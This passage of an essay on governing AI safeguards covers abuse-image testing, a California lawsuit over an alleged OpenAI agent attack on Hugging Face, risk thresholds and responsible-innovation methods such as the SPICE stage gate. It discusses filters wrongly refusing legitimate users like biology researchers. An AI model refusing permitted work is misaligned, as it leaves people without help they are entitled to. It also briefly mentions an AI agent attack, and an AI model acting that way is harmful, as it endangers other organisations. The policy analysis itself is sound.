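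Developers therefore either avoid such tests or use harmless substitutes. *Position* describes an experiment in which image models trained on pictures of blond people and, separately, pictures of people with glasses could then produce blond people with glasses, although the training pictures included none. This suggests that removing abuse images from the training data may not be enough if a model can combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography. The substitute can reveal a danger, but a good result on glasses doesn't show that a safeguard would stop a model from producing abuse images.

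Report counts don't reliably show how well safeguards work after release. *Position* cites more than 440,000 reports linked to AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, compared with 7,000 in 2023–2024. In January 2026, however, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had submitted the vast majority of AI-related reports for 2025 after finding abuse material in data it had collected for training. Much of the rise may therefore come from better searching of training data.

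*Position* calls for secure testing by vetted institutions. The UK government proposed a law in November 2025 that would let authorised bodies carry out such tests. Under such a scheme, an outsider could learn whether a model had failed without anyone else needing to see the images.

### When a safeguard falls short

The mildest response to a failure is a patch, which makes sense when the weakness is narrow and testers can confirm the repair works. If red-teamers keep breaking a filter with variants of one attack, another patch will probably not last, and the company should restrict access while it redesigns the filter. The company can limit a risky function to vetted users or withdraw a model from staff as well as customers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI restricted access to the research model involved, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks,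 Safety Failures*.

A pause is appropriate when the company doesn't understand the failure or can't contain it. The pause needs a condition for restarting, such as a successful test of the repaired system by people who didn't build it. Otherwise, commercial pressure may determine when the pause ends.

These responses are largely up to the company, but courts can also have a say through liability cases. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. The state wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, who blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

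OpenAI says the California attorney general's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has yet tested the allegations.

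The two legal claims create different incentives. California alleges that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. That claim, like fines for breaking a safety framework, gives companies a reason to promise less. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so vaguer promises would offer less protection against it.

The suit could also produce evidence that voluntary arrangements don't provide. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the court orders OpenAI to disclose more, the state's lawyers may learn more about how the safeguards operated than OpenAI's assessors are allowed to publish. The public might still not see the disclosed records if the court seals them or the parties settle.

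## Who should decide which effects a safeguard must have?

A court or an evaluator can judge whether a safeguard did enough only if someone has decided how much is enough. At present, AI companies mostly decide this themselves. They can learn a safeguard's effects and drawbacks from testing, but not which harms matter most or how much risk other people should have to bear.

### Choices that testing can't settle

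In the earlier false-alarm example, a company that chooses the stricter filter accepts about 9,800 more false alarms for each extra harmful conversation caught. More testing would make that ratio more precise, but it couldn't show whether the trade is worthwhile. That depends partly on how much the company cares about legitimate users who are wrongly refused, such as a vaccine researcher who gives up after the third refusal.

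Companies also disagree about which harms count. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, xAI set its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and did little other damage would count under xAI's definition but not under OpenAI's. Thresholds in dollars give more weight to harm in rich countries, because $1 billion of damage could ruin a small, poor country but would have little effect on the American economy. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that thresholds based on what a model can do are poorly suited to risks such as violations of fundamental rights.

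Older industries have had to set numerical limits on acceptable risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets these limits, but somebody had to choose them. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the regulator chose the limit, not the companies.

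Many AI developers compare a new model's risk with a moving baseline, such as a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then rise without anyone noticing. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth model after the original could be about 2.6 times as risky.

None of the twelve developers in Stelling and colleagues' study documented how it decided what level of risk to accept, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts this with other dangerous technologies in the United States, for which elected representatives, regulators and experts largely set the limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey of experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds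 for intolerable risk from AI.

Developers have no special authority over how much danger the public should accept, even if they understand their models better than any regulator does. That understanding is, however, a good reason to let them choose how to meet a limit.

### Four dimensions of responsible innovation

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is an approach to making such choices while a technology is still easy to change. The European Commission took it up in 2011, after food scares and the controversy over genetically modified crops had damaged public trust in science. Few delegates at the first workshop in Brussels had heard of RRI, and the organisers asked them to help define it (Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, 2021, *An unfinished journey*). René von Schomberg, a philosopher at the Commission, wrote the definition that people still cite. It describes a transparent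 process in which innovators and others in society "become mutually responsive to each other" as they consider whether an innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable.

In Britain, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten's *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013) set out a more practical version with four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. An AI company could use these to set the requirements for a filter on biology questions.

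Anticipation means considering possible effects, intended or not, before they occur. The company might ask what would happen if the filter refused hospital laboratories during an outbreak, or if most of the people it blocked moved to an open-weight model. The evidence that it had done this would be a set of scenarios, dated before it fixed the requirements, with a note of what each one changed in them. After a year, an outsider could check how many real incidents resembled any of the scenarios.

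Reflexivity means examining one's own assumptions and interests. The team might notice that they consider false alarms minor because none of them is a biologist, or that they chose a weak attacker for the threat model because the filter could stop it. This is the hardest dimension to verify, since anyone can write a thoughtful paragraph about their own biases. A list of the assumptions behind each number, with written objections from someone who gains nothing from the launch, would be better evidence.

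Inclusion means involving the people a decision affects. For the filter, these include virologists, patients waiting for new drugs, and members of the public who would be at risk in an attack. The company should ask them which trade-offs they would accept. It should also publish how it chose the participants, what it told them, and what they recommended, including any minority view.

Responsiveness means that the company changes its plans because of what it has learned. The company can show this by providing the requirements from before and after the consultation, with a reason for each recommendation it rejected. If it consults people about ten safeguards and never changes a requirement, it is probably not listening.

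### The SPICE balloon

British research funders tried this approach on SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project that began in 2010 to study whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Its researchers planned to test part of a delivery system by spraying water from a balloon tethered one kilometre up.

The water was harmless, and the project had passed an ethical review. But this would have been Britain's first field trial of climate-engineering technology, so the funders added a stage gate, a point at which a project has to meet stated criteria before it can continue. An aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, two social scientists and a member of a civil society group sat on the panel. Macnaghten (2023), in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*, lists the five criteria and the results:

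| Criterion | Result |
|---|---|
| The trial is safe, and its main risks are identified, managed and acceptable | Passed |
| It complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders | Passed pending |
| The team has described future uses and their effects, and has a way to review them as new information emerges | Passed pending |
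| The team has a way to learn what the public and others think of those uses | Passed pending |

The funders withheld permission while the last three criteria were outstanding, and in 2012 the team called the trial off. People involved gave different reasons. In Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team, said the funder had taken a very long time and "we've had enough of waiting". There was also a patent dispute. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* reports that two team members were named on an application for the balloon technology. They had told the funders before the project received its £1.6 million grant, but some of their colleagues had only recently learned the details. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought the outstanding criteria were reason enough to postpone the trial.

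It is therefore unclear whether the gate alone would have ended the trial. But the gate did delay it, and a panel that considered only safety and legality would have had no grounds to do so.

In public workshops on SPICE, almost all participants were willing to let the trial go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using the technology. Their answers depended on whether the question was about the experiment or its purpose. An AI company could make the mistake of asking people whether they object to an identity check, when the more important question is whom the check should keep out.

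Macnaghten also ran seven discussion groups on the technology in 2012. Before accepting it, participants wanted, among other things, to be confident that researchers could foresee the side effects and that someone could govern its use effectively. Similarly, when the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP, 2023) asked members of the public to rank the risks of AI, they cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. Publishing a numerical limit may therefore do little to reassure people who don't trust whoever enforces it.

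### Five keys and many indicators

The Commission soon ran into a problem that AI safety commitments also have today, which is that counting activities is much easier than telling whether they had the intended effect. By 2014, it was describing RRI in terms of six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, ethics, science education, open access to research, and governance. Owen and colleagues explain that these mostly came from topics in an existing funding programme, so staff could carry on with work they already knew. The Commission then dropped governance because it seemed too hard to implement.

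In 2015, an expert group published indicators for measuring progress, including some for social justice and sustainability to try to preserve the wider aims. Over time, however, the measures became tied to the five keys. A university could score well by publishing more open-access papers or appointing more women, both worthwhile, without asking whether its research was heading in a direction society wanted. Owen and colleagues, who helped to develop RRI, argue that the keys displaced its more ambitious purpose, though they concede that the keys were practical and easy for researchers to understand.

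The Commission set aside €462 million for the programme that funded RRI between 2014 and 2020, and paid for about 150 projects. An earlier project, MoRRI, was meant to monitor RRI's development and benefits. It produced 36 indicators, but many described activities or conditions, such as the share of open-access papers. Its evidence of benefits came largely from case studies and researchers' own reports, which can't show what would have happened without RRI.

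Owen and colleagues say that institutions adopted RRI unevenly. They name community building among its most lasting legacies but cite no measured reduction in harm. It is also unclear what an evaluator should measure. In *Responsible innovation scholarship*, Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 300 articles from the field's main journal and listed more than 60 related concepts and approaches. They see this variety as a strength, but it means that two evaluators could study different things under the name "responsible innovation". The case for using RRI on safeguards therefore rests mostly on argument and a few examples such as SPICE.

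### Little use by AI developers so far

There is little sign that any AI developer has used RRI to set a safeguard's requirements. The closest proposal is *Design Concept* (2026), which suggests ways to get employees of AI companies to reflect on the geopolitical effects of their work. It doesn't test them, and it acknowledges that reflection alone can't guarantee more responsible technology.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) adapts all four dimensions, but for scientists who use AI. It replaces anticipation with monitoring and reflexivity with disclosure. Monitoring and disclosure are easier to check than anticipation and reflexivity, but a scientist can disclose every use of a chatbot without reflecting on any of them. The proposal at least keeps indicators of compliance separate from indicators of effect.

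Developers have consulted the public without calling it RRI. In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of asking more than 1,000 people how its models should behave by default. It changed some of its rules in response and explained why it had rejected or postponed other changes. This is good evidence of responsiveness, but OpenAI asked how a model should behave and did not ask how often a safeguard may fail.

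Outside the companies, *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents who discussed an AI system for distributing electricity during shortages. Deciding whose power to cut is similar to deciding whose questions a filter may block. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports recommendations from a one-day event with 99 participants. A citizens' assembly usually lasts longer than a day, and its members are chosen by lottery to study an issue and advise on it.

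### Objections

A judgement about acceptable risk doesn't have to change with every model, so it can come from public deliberation, even though deliberation is slow, as Hunt complained, and AI companies replace their models within months. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society will bear, and that working slowly helps them do it. They would be a poor choice for responding to a newly published jailbreak. A developer or regulator could convene an assembly every few years and apply its limits to each release in between.

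Consultation can also make a decision look legitimate without changing it. The researcher Melanie Smallman compared ten years of British public debates about new technologies with reports by experts and policymakers. The public tended to see unpredictable risks as inherent in new technology, while experts and policymakers thought more research would make the risks manageable. Smallman concluded that the debates had limited impact on policy. A company can reduce this danger by promising in advance to answer every recommendation publicly, but a panel that can withhold approval, as at SPICE, has much more control over the decision.

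A public panel can't see secret intelligence about attackers, or the dangerous requests that get past a filter. It can still decide on trade-offs in advance. For example, it might accept a filter that blocks 1% of legitimate biology questions if the filter lowers the yearly chance of a deadly attack by one in 1,000, but not if the reduction is only one in a million. Reviewers with security clearance could then judge which figure is closer to the filter's actual effect. The public would have to trust these reviewers, so the reviewers should be independent of both the AI company and the agency that supplied the intelligence.

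The most serious objection is that firms racing each other have little reason to respond. Reflection takes time, and a company that delays a launch to consult people may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), a study of people who work on AI, one participant attributed their team's fieldwork to the "luxury of time" at a research institute. Others in the study had less time, and employees of a company rushing to release a model probably have less still.

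As long as RRI is voluntary, careful companies can lose business to less careful ones, which is another reason for rules that apply to every company. A regulator could set the limits after public deliberation and let each company choose its safeguards, though careful companies might still lose business to developers in countries without such limits.
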